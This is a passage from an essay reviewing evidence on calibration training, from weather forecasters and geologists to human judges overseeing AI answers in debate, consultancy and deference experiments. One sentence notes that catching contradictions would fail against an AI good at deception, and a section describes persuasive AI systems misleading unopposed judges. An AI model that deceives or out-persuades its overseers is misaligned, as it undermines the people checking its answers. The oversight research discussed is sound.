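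Even the second pair did much better than most beginners. In a classroom exercise by Alpert and Raiffa, Harvard business students gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answer, but 41% of the ranges missed it. After a round of feedback, 23% still missed.

The better-calibrated pair were not clearly better at telling predictable days from unpredictable ones. When they gave wider ranges, their best guesses were only slightly further from the truth. The overconfident pair's probabilities seem to have been more informative. When they gave a five-degree range a 40% chance, their best guess was off by 4.8 degrees on average, compared with 1.1 degrees when they gave it 80%. They said 80% only eight times, however. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* describes a similar weakness in the Weather Service's rain forecasts, which were relatively well calibrated but somewhat poor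 at distinguishing when it would rain from when it would not.

Another of the 1973 experiments shows how narrow a practised skill can be. Fourteen forecasters in St Louis estimated the chance of rain at each of five gauges, and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The chance for the whole area can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge, and it should usually be higher, because rain may miss the gauge and fall somewhere else. Yet on 59 of 770 occasions, the forecasters gave the whole area a lower chance than one of the gauges. On 685, they gave it the same chance as the gauge where they thought rain was most likely.

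Murphy and Winkler think the forecasters probably misunderstood the question about the whole area. The forecasters' daily work gave them feedback from a single official gauge, so they had never had to learn the difference between a forecast for that gauge and one for the whole area.

### Practice, selection or better evidence

The usual explanation for good calibration in these professions is that people judge many similar cases and soon get a clear answer. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason why prompt answers matter. People who know how all the earlier cases turned out should always expect to be well calibrated, but people who don't know should expect it only if they think the cases are independent.

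A geologist might think a region has oil either everywhere or nowhere, with equal probability, and so give each of 20 planned wells a 50% chance. If she hears no results until the end, her record will show 20 successes or none, and she will look badly calibrated although 50% was reasonable every time. If she hears about the first well before judging the second, she can give the other 19 a chance close to 0% or 100%. The feedback improves her record by teaching her about the region, but she learns nothing about her own judgement. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspect that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

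Real geologists have to wait for drilling results, and some have overestimated their chances of finding oil. According to published accounts, when geologists at Royal Dutch Shell gave a site a 40% chance of containing oil, they found it less than 20% of the time. Professional futurists wait even longer. A researcher for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving studied forecasts made at least ten years ahead and had the preliminary impression that even the most respected futurists of the 1950s to the 1990s were not very accurate.

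Weather forecasters have other advantages besides fast feedback, though. Tomorrow's weather is easier to predict than technology ten years from now, and forecasters have plentiful data and good computer models. In the third of the 1973 experiments, a statistical system produced rain probabilities that scored slightly better than those of experienced forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and slightly worse than those of forecasters in Seattle. If a formula can do about as well as the forecasters, much of their success may come from the evidence they have rather than from what they have learned about themselves through feedback.

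A rival explanation is that people who judge badly leave the profession or never rise in it. Some participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments used probabilities well before training. If a profession kept only people like them, everyone in it would be well calibrated even if nobody had learned anything.

This is more plausible for bridge than for weather forecasting. A bridge player's rank depends directly on how well she judges contracts. But the Weather Service already had a staff of forecasters when it introduced rain probabilities across the country in 1965, so it can't have hired most of them for their skill at a task that was not yet part of the job.

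Following the same people over time is a better way to separate learning from selection. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) discusses a field experiment of this kind that Murphy and Harald Daan ran at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. The experiment compared forecasts from its first and second years, and later researchers cite it as evidence that feedback on calibration helps working forecasters. But the forecasters also had another year of experience by the second year, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

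### Courses for employees

Shell gave its geologists quicker feedback by using old cases from its archives. It removed the results, asked the geologists how likely each site was to contain oil, and then told them what the drilling had found. Afterwards, according to one account, the geologists found oil at about three in ten of the sites they had given a 30% chance. This is an impressive change on the task that mattered to the company. But there was no untrained group to compare them with, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the training and how much from, say, better surveys.

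Hubbard Decision Research, which sells the course that Kelly and Mandel tested on intelligence analysts, says it has trained well over 1,000 people. It reports that 80% are fully calibrated after the fifth exercise in a half-day workshop, 10% improve but do not become fully calibrated, and 10% do not improve.

The company allows for chance when it decides who is calibrated, which is reasonable but can make a short test easy to pass. Suppose an exercise asks for ten ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the answer, and eight hits are enough to pass. A person whose ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time would still pass more than half the time. The company also counts how many people are calibrated at the end of the workshop, when they have just practised on several similar sets of questions.

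The company's better evidence comes from Giga Information Group, a firm that sold research on the IT industry. In January 1997, sixteen Giga analysts who had taken the training judged 20 predictions about the industry, such as whether Intel would release a certain chip by 1 June. Sixteen chief information officers from Giga's client organisations, who had not taken the training, judged the same predictions. The analysts' confidence closely matched how often they were right, while the officers were very overconfident.

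This test is stronger evidence than a quiz at the end of a workshop because it used real events and had a comparison group. But people were not assigned to the course at random. The analysts, unlike the clients, studied the industry for a living, so they might have been better calibrated even before the course.

Coefficient Giving became interested in such courses because it often expresses its own judgements about grants as probabilities. For example, it gave one criminal justice campaign a 20% chance of success, and a particular kind of advanced technology a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The campaign forecast can be checked fairly soon, but the technology forecast may not be settled for two decades. Even then, a single result can't show whether the organisation's 10% forecasts come true one time in ten.

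One of its employees attended Hubbard's webinar with two people from other organisations. Those two were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions and perfectly calibrated on the last. The employee, who had practised with a calibration game before, found this "somewhat inspiring". The only measured improvement was in two people's quiz answers over one session. The hope that the training would also lead to better grants was plausible but untested. To test it, the organisation would have to score many forecasts about its grants from both trained and untrained staff.

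### People who train themselves

*Takeaways from calibration training* is a personal account by Olli, who answered about 250 questions in each of two apps and made about 100 predictions about everyday life. He was right on 75% of the 63 answers he gave at 80% confidence, and on 56% of the 101 he gave at 60%. Chance could easily explain the gaps between his confidence and his accuracy, so he was well calibrated at those two levels. He describes his first attempt as not great but not that bad and gives no figures for it, so his results don't show that he improved. A reader's comment nevertheless concludes that the practice worked.

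Olli thinks he is poorly calibrated above 90%. He once gave only a 90% chance to still having peanut butter at home, although he had eaten some a couple of days earlier and would have remembered finishing it. He suspects that he was afraid of being wrong or seeming overconfident, and had too little practice with things he simply knows. He has only an impression of his calibration in this range, and checking it would take a long record of very confident answers.

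His calibration also felt worse whenever he switched to a new type of question. He considers immediate feedback crucial and says that without it he could be far off in a new setting. When he forecast past events whose outcomes he didn't know, he consistently expected things to happen more often than they had.

In another case, he misapplied a rule he had learned. His university cafeteria had served oranges two days in a row, and he wanted to predict whether it would serve them on the third. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for cases where one knows nothing else, gives a 75% chance. That felt too high to him, so he said 60%, and the cafeteria served pears. He realised that he had eaten there dozens of times and had some idea of how often each fruit appeared, but had not made the effort to use that knowledge. The Good Judgment Project trains forecasters to start with past frequencies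 like these.

He also noticed that only three of the ten events he had given a two-thirds chance had happened. He calculates that a perfectly calibrated person would do this badly only 2% of the time. He found that he tended to say two-thirds when he couldn't think of similar cases or his intuitions conflicted. This may be a real habit, but the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests, because he noticed the pattern after going through his results. If a perfectly calibrated person used six levels of confidence and made ten predictions at each, the chance of doing this badly on at least one level would be about 11%. He could test his explanation by recording his next few dozen two-thirds predictions.

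The evidence about Calibrate is thinner. Its maker, Luise, describes it as a computer game that takes about half an hour, in which players get rich by investing in a calibrated way. She measured the calibration of 11 test players, and at a quick look their results resembled those of much longer courses. She calls her analysis "very low-powered". The game worked less well for ranges than for multiple-choice questions, the opposite of the pattern among the intelligence analysts, but with so few players the difference may be due to chance.

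Raemon could report only a hopeful impression of his puzzle-based training when he wrote *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*. He wanted to find out quickly whether it worked and to give up if it didn't. That is sensible, but if everybody did it, most published accounts would describe methods that had seemed to work for their authors, some of them only by chance.

### How people can seem to improve without learning

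Suppose a company has 100 employees who are all exactly ten points overconfident and always will be. They take a 20-question test. Luck typically moves the result of such a short test by about ten points, so suppose for simplicity that half of them appear 20 points overconfident and the other half appear perfectly calibrated. The company sends the 50 who appeared overconfident to a course that teaches them nothing.

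When these 50 take another test, luck again makes half of them appear 20 points overconfident and half appear perfectly calibrated, so their average falls from 20 points to ten. This drop is regression to the mean, though it looks as if the course halved their overconfidence. People chosen for an extreme result tend to get a more ordinary one next time, because the luck behind the first result often doesn't repeat.

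Selection can make the course look even better. If the 25 people who did badly twice lose interest and only the other 25 write about their experience, every account will come from someone whose overconfidence fell from 20 points to zero.

Suppose the course does teach something. The test is always about the populations of cities, and everyone learns to take ten points off their confidence on such questions. The employees are now well calibrated on the test, but they are still ten points overconfident at work, where the questions look different, so their improvement doesn't help the company.

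These problems affect some reports more than others. Shell's geologists had a bad record before their course, so some of their improvement might have happened anyway. But a gap of more than 20 points is too large to be luck unless they had judged very few sites. Practice on familiar questions is the bigger concern for Hubbard's workshops and for Olli, who noticed the difference himself when the questions changed. Selection affects almost everything people choose to publish about their own training. Olli's reader wishes for such accounts from a dozen people. These would be much more useful if the people signed up beforehand, recorded their first results and reported back even if they quit.

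### What people do and what they avoid

Personal and workplace reports are better evidence about whether people will do the training than about its effects. Olli voluntarily answered hundreds of questions, and Hubbard's figures suggest that many employers will pay for half a day of practice. To train large numbers of people, a method must be something they will keep doing as well as effective in a laboratory.

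People in these reports also skipped parts of the practice. Krawczyk and Wilamowski asked players to forecast every hand if they could, but the average player forecast only about 12 of 27. If players mostly skipped the hands they found hardest to judge, their records would make them look better than they were. Olli made far fewer predictions about his own life than quiz answers, perhaps because he had to think of the personal questions himself.

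He has also partly stopped using probabilities for things he is almost sure of, and prefers to treat some of them as known. This is reasonable for peanut butter, but it means he gets the least practice where he feels least calibrated. Calibration games may add to this problem, because their designers tend to choose questions hard enough to be interesting. A designer could provide the missing practice by including many easy questions for which 97% is an honest answer, along with a few that only look easy.

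## Experiments with human judges of AI answers

In one experiment on judging AI answers, all the judges practised on a calibration game, so nobody can tell whether it helped. Other experiments show that such training would have to help judges recognise when a usually correct AI is wrong. People mostly did this too poorly to do better than someone who accepted every answer.

### A calibration game before judging debates

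Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people to judge answers to questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In a debate, two copies of a language model that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge then said how likely each answer was to be right.

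Khan and colleagues hired 30 people as judges and gave them a week of practice on 24 easier questions. After each question, the judges learned the right answer and saw an overall score. The score was quadratic, like the Brier score, so judges should have scored best by reporting their true confidence. But they found the score confusing, and many thought they should always state the highest confidence allowed.

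Their mistake is understandable, because a judge who overstates her confidence scores higher on every question she gets right, and in 24 questions she has few chances to notice that the occasional large loss outweighs those gains.

Khan and colleagues removed the score and told the judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence. They also had every judge complete a calibration game made by the forecasting website Metaculus, which took one to two hours, paid at the usual $35 an hour. By then they had cut the group to 21, keeping people who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their answers well.

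In the main test, these 21 people made 953 judgements about 47 questions. They chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, while judges who saw no arguments got 60% right. Judges were also right more often when they were more confident. In debates where the judge only read the arguments, judges gave at least 75% confidence on 65% of questions and got 94% of those right. Since they were right 88% of the time overall, they must have got about 77% of the rest right.

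The judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and in debates they were underconfident. The response scale may explain part of the underconfidence. It stopped at 95%, so a judge who was right every time would still have looked five points underconfident. The game may also have made the judges more cautious, as the commercial course seems to have done with the intelligence analysts.

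The study can't show whether the game improved the judges' calibration. Khan and colleagues had no group of judges who skipped the game, and they did not measure calibration just before and just after it. The judges had also practised with feedback, been through a selection process and received new instructions. Separating these influences would have required assigning the game to some judges at random and hiring many more of them. With 21 judges split into two groups, a comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations (measured across judges) or more, whereas Stone and Opel's feedback reduced overconfidence by about half a standard deviation.

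Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every debate that a judge got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. More careful judges could have avoided some of these mistakes, but even an excellent training game would have left most of them in place. Better debaters would probably have helped more.

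When Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that several judges gave to each answer, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which was higher than with a simple majority vote. This supports pooling judgements by confidence. However, each judge saw a newly generated debate, so some of the gain may have come from averaging over good and bad debates. Raters who all label the same text would not get any such gain.

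### Why a judge has to beat deference

In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, a judge who always agreed with the AI would have scored 50%, so 78% was a clear improvement. An AI that gives its own best answer is usually harder to improve on. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people with older OpenAI models on questions where the AI's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

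Anyone can score 75% on such questions by accepting every answer without reading it. A judge improves on that only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. If she rejects a share *c* of the AI's wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones, her accuracy is:

0.75(1 − *f*) + 0.25*c*

This is above 75% only if *c* is more than three times *f*, because the AI gives three right answers for every wrong one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, *c* has to be more than 19 times *f*. To meet these conditions, a judge who catches 60% of the mistakes must reject less than 20% of the right answers in the first case, and less than about 3% in the second. Her task therefore gets harder as the AI improves, even if its remaining mistakes are no harder to spot.

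#### Questioning the AI

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI got exactly one of the four wrong. People first answered alone, then questioned the AI for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

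| | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| Before any help | 55% |
| After questioning the AI | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning the AI | 73% |
| Accepting the AI's answer every time | 75% |

The AI helped people a great deal, but the two groups together were right only 71% of the time, significantly less often than if they had accepted every answer. The group that read both arguments did four points better than the other, but this difference could have been due to chance.

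Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI was wrong, or about 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they also rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. To avoid lowering accuracy overall, they needed to correct three times that share of its wrong answers, or 54%. When they overruled the AI, they were right only about 41% of the time, so a developer who accepted all their corrections would have made the data less accurate.

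Not all of the 72 successes came from good judgement. In 20 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

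On questions where the AI was wrong, people who had read arguments for both answers were more accurate than people who had not, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Those who had read the arguments still had worse Brier scores overall, because the other group put more trust in an AI that was usually right. A training game meant to help players catch an AI's mistakes may therefore teach them to trust it more, if it shows them a realistic mix of answers and scores them on every answer.

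#### Checking the answer online

People in that experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no other source to consult. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions on the same subjects. Participants stated their confidence, read the AI's answer and reasoning, stated their confidence again, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and then gave a final probability. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

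The people with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Neither group beat the 75% they could have scored by deferring, despite about 16 hours of research per person. The list may have failed because it was poor, as experts thought that only about 40% of its questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. People in the second wave were offered a $15 bonus for each right answer on most of the questions, and the list made no clear difference to their results.

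More worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less when it was wrong, so they did learn something from the research. But if a judge starts out well calibrated and weighs new evidence correctly, her average confidence in false answers can't go up. These people either trusted the AI too little at the start or read too much into what they found.

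Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, suggesting that people may have become more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This is plausible, since a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. But the experiment does not prove that seeing the AI's answer caused the problem, because searching for the questions the AI got wrong may have led people to misleading websites anyway. To find out, researchers would need to compare these participants with a large group who researched the same questions without seeing an answer.

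Recchia and colleagues recruited ten such people, who were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the people who saw the AI's answers. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions. But one would expect the narrow spread among the 106 if most of them largely adopted the same AI answers. Doing so would protect weak judges from their own mistakes and deprive the developer of the best judges' corrections.

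In *Confirmation Bias*, the later conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) limit their negative results to the simple methods and settings they tested. Other methods can beat deferring to the AI. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system did so by using human judgements only where the AI was least confident, so the person didn't have to decide when to overrule it.

### Learning how far to trust an AI's confidence

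A judge can use an AI's stated confidence to decide which answers to doubt, but she first has to learn what the number means. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 people could learn this from 50 rounds of practice, which took most of them about nine minutes.

In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. They found out immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgement. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

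The AI was right half the time in every group, but Li and Steyvers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. For one group, confidence above 50% suggested that the AI was right. For another, the AI was overconfident, and only confidence above 75% suggested this. For a third, the AI was underconfident, and any confidence above 25% suggested that it was right. For the last group, they reversed the scale, so that the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

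| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the share of wrong answers people accepted fell from 62% to 19%, and by the end they accepted 92% of the right ones, so they had not just become more suspicious in general. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers improved, which feedback rarely achieved in the older calibration experiments. There was no group without feedback, but growing familiarity with the task can't explain the results, because people in different groups learned opposite lessons from the same kind of practice.

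Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight she gives to its stated confidence. After each round, both numbers change in proportion to how wrong her expectation was. Suppose *b* and *w* both start at 0.6, close to the values the researchers estimated, and an overconfident AI says it is 90% sure. Under the model, she expects the answer to be right with 87% probability. If the answer is wrong, the typical learning rates in that group lower *b* to about 0.2 and *w* to about 0.5. The next time the AI says 90%, she expects it to be right with 79% probability.

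With the reversed scale, *w* has to become negative, but for many people it never did. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of this group as non-learners because they were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% were non-learners. The non-learners with the reversed scale had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned to treat it as a bad one.

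This experiment is encouraging because the practice was so short and raters could use the skill. But the skill was unusually easy to learn, because the AI's confidence was the only clue, it related to accuracy in the same way in every round, and people saw the correct answer immediately. A real system may be overconfident about law and underconfident about arithmetic, and an update may change both. Li and Steyvers did not test whether people remembered the lesson later or could apply it to another AI. A developer could also correct the AI's confidence numbers instead of training people to do it, as with raters' own confidence.

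### Knowing one's own ability

A judge also needs to know how good her own judgement is to decide whether to follow it or the AI's. The strategy can be as simple as answering the questions she knows and deferring on the rest. Recchia and colleagues think this strategy partly explains why, in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. They reanalysed the data from that experiment and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot on factual questions were less likely to get them right.

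*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) measured the value of this self-knowledge. In the experiment, 732 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. Of the participants, 493 saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and the other 239 never saw one. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Participants knew that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

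The researchers measured each person's accuracy and overconfidence on the photographs they judged without AI help. They use "calibration" to mean only the size of a person's average overconfidence or underconfidence. Baruch, whose opposite errors cancelled out, would count as perfectly calibrated by that measure.

People were right 65.5% of the time without the AI, and its help raised this by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among people of equal ability, the help was worth about 1.4 points more to those whose calibration was one standard deviation better. The estimates imply the following gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure:

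| | Poor calibration | Good calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Overconfident people did worse mainly on photographs where the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it too often, while underconfident people did worse mainly on those where it was wrong. About four in five participants were overconfident, and 68% of those who saw the AI's estimates would have done better by copying them.

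Caplin and colleagues also calculated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. Without the AI, the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points. AI help reduced it to 3.9, and with perfect calibration it would have fallen to 2.3. The researchers conclude that calibration is a promising target for training, and cite Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments among their reasons.

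That conclusion goes further than their experiment, which measured calibration but did not try to change it. Well-calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read the AI's estimate, which the researchers did not measure. The result did hold when they adjusted for scores on a short intelligence test. If training only lowers people's confidence, it could help the overconfident majority but make underconfident people defer even more.

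Helping a worker also differs from overseeing an AI. A person of low ability who knows her limits gains the most here largely because she can defer to a better judge. This improves her accuracy, but if she were a rater, her labels would mostly repeat the AI's answers. To correct the AI's mistakes, she would have to be more confident in her own view on the cases it gets wrong and less confident on the others, which requires self-monitoring.

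### Persuasive systems and divided experts

The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates heard arguments from 2023 models, and later systems argue better. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than people who persuade for a living or in competition. A judge who has learned how confident to be after hearing one model's arguments may therefore be overconfident after hearing a more persuasive model's.

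The effect of a model's persuasiveness on judges depends on whether anyone argues back. Khan and colleagues varied their models' persuasiveness and used other language models as judges. The judges became less accurate when a more persuasive consultant argued unopposed, but more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. The judges in these debates could trust the marked quotations, but many disputes have no such text to settle them. When the researchers removed the quotations and left only arguments, the language-model judges did worse.

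Training also needs an answer key, but experts sometimes can't agree on one, as when expert raters disagree about AI replies in mental health. A game would then teach raters either one expert's opinions or how to predict the majority, depending on which it used for scoring.

Khan and colleagues selected their judges partly by how often they agreed with each other, and found afterwards that ranking people by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. But they had deliberately used questions that every careful reader of the story had answered the same way. When experts are divided, a rater who often disagrees with her colleagues may be careless, or she may have noticed a problem the others missed.

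### Judging one claim at a time

Most of these experiments asked the judge for one verdict on a whole answer, which reveals little about how she reached it. Researchers could instead split each answer into separate claims and ask her whether each claim is true and how sure she is. They could then separately measure how well she tells true claims from false ones (discrimination) and how well her confidence separates her right verdicts from her wrong ones (self-monitoring).

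Suppose a set of AI answers contains 100 claims, of which 80 are true. Two judges, Ana and Ben, give identical verdicts. Each accepts 72 of the true claims and rejects 12 of the 20 false ones, so each is right 84 times and catches 60% of the errors. A judge who accepted every claim would be right 80 times, only four fewer, but would catch no errors.

Now suppose that Ana is 80% sure of every verdict, while Ben averages 88% on his right verdicts and 60% on his wrong ones. Their discrimination is the same, but only Ben's confidence helps a developer decide which verdicts to check. A training game might improve judges' discrimination without making their confidence more informative, or the reverse. With a single score for the whole answer, the developer could not tell which had changed.

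This approach would also help to explain why research made people more confident in wrong answers. If a judge verified one claim and then became surer of others she had not checked, researchers could see this in the claim-by-claim record. They would also collect more judgements from the same number of answers, because each answer contains several claims. However, claims in the same answer are often right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated claims.

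Somebody would still have to establish whether each claim was true, which is expensive in law or medicine. An answer can also mislead by omission even if every claim in it is correct, so judges would also need to give a verdict on the whole answer. Splitting answers up does not guarantee better verdicts. Recchia and colleagues tried an automated system that broke answers into facts and checked each one by searching the web, and it did no better than asking a model the question directly.

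### From better judgements to better models

No published experiment seems to have trained raters with a game, trained a model on their labels, and compared it with a model trained on other raters' labels. Recchia and colleagues came closest to testing the later steps, but they used people who happened to judge well rather than people trained with a game.

After the first experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning the AI on 72 new questions. The model was right 75% of the time without this help. Imitating one participant's conversations raised that to 84.9%, but this was the best result from 192 people, so luck may have contributed. The researchers think these long conversations mainly gave the model more chances to correct itself. After the second experiment, they trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of how the two best participants did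 their research. It then produced similar research for 362 other questions, but its answers were no better with that research than when it was simply asked.

We can infer little from these failures about labels from trained raters, because the researchers were teaching models to imitate a process, while a reward model learns from verdicts. A proper trial could begin without training any model. Researchers would randomly assign raters to play a game or to spend the same number of paid hours on ordinary rating, then have both groups label the same items, including some that most people get wrong. They would then correct both groups' confidence for known biases and pool each group's labels. If the game group's labels were no better after that, training two models to compare the two sets of labels would be a waste of money.
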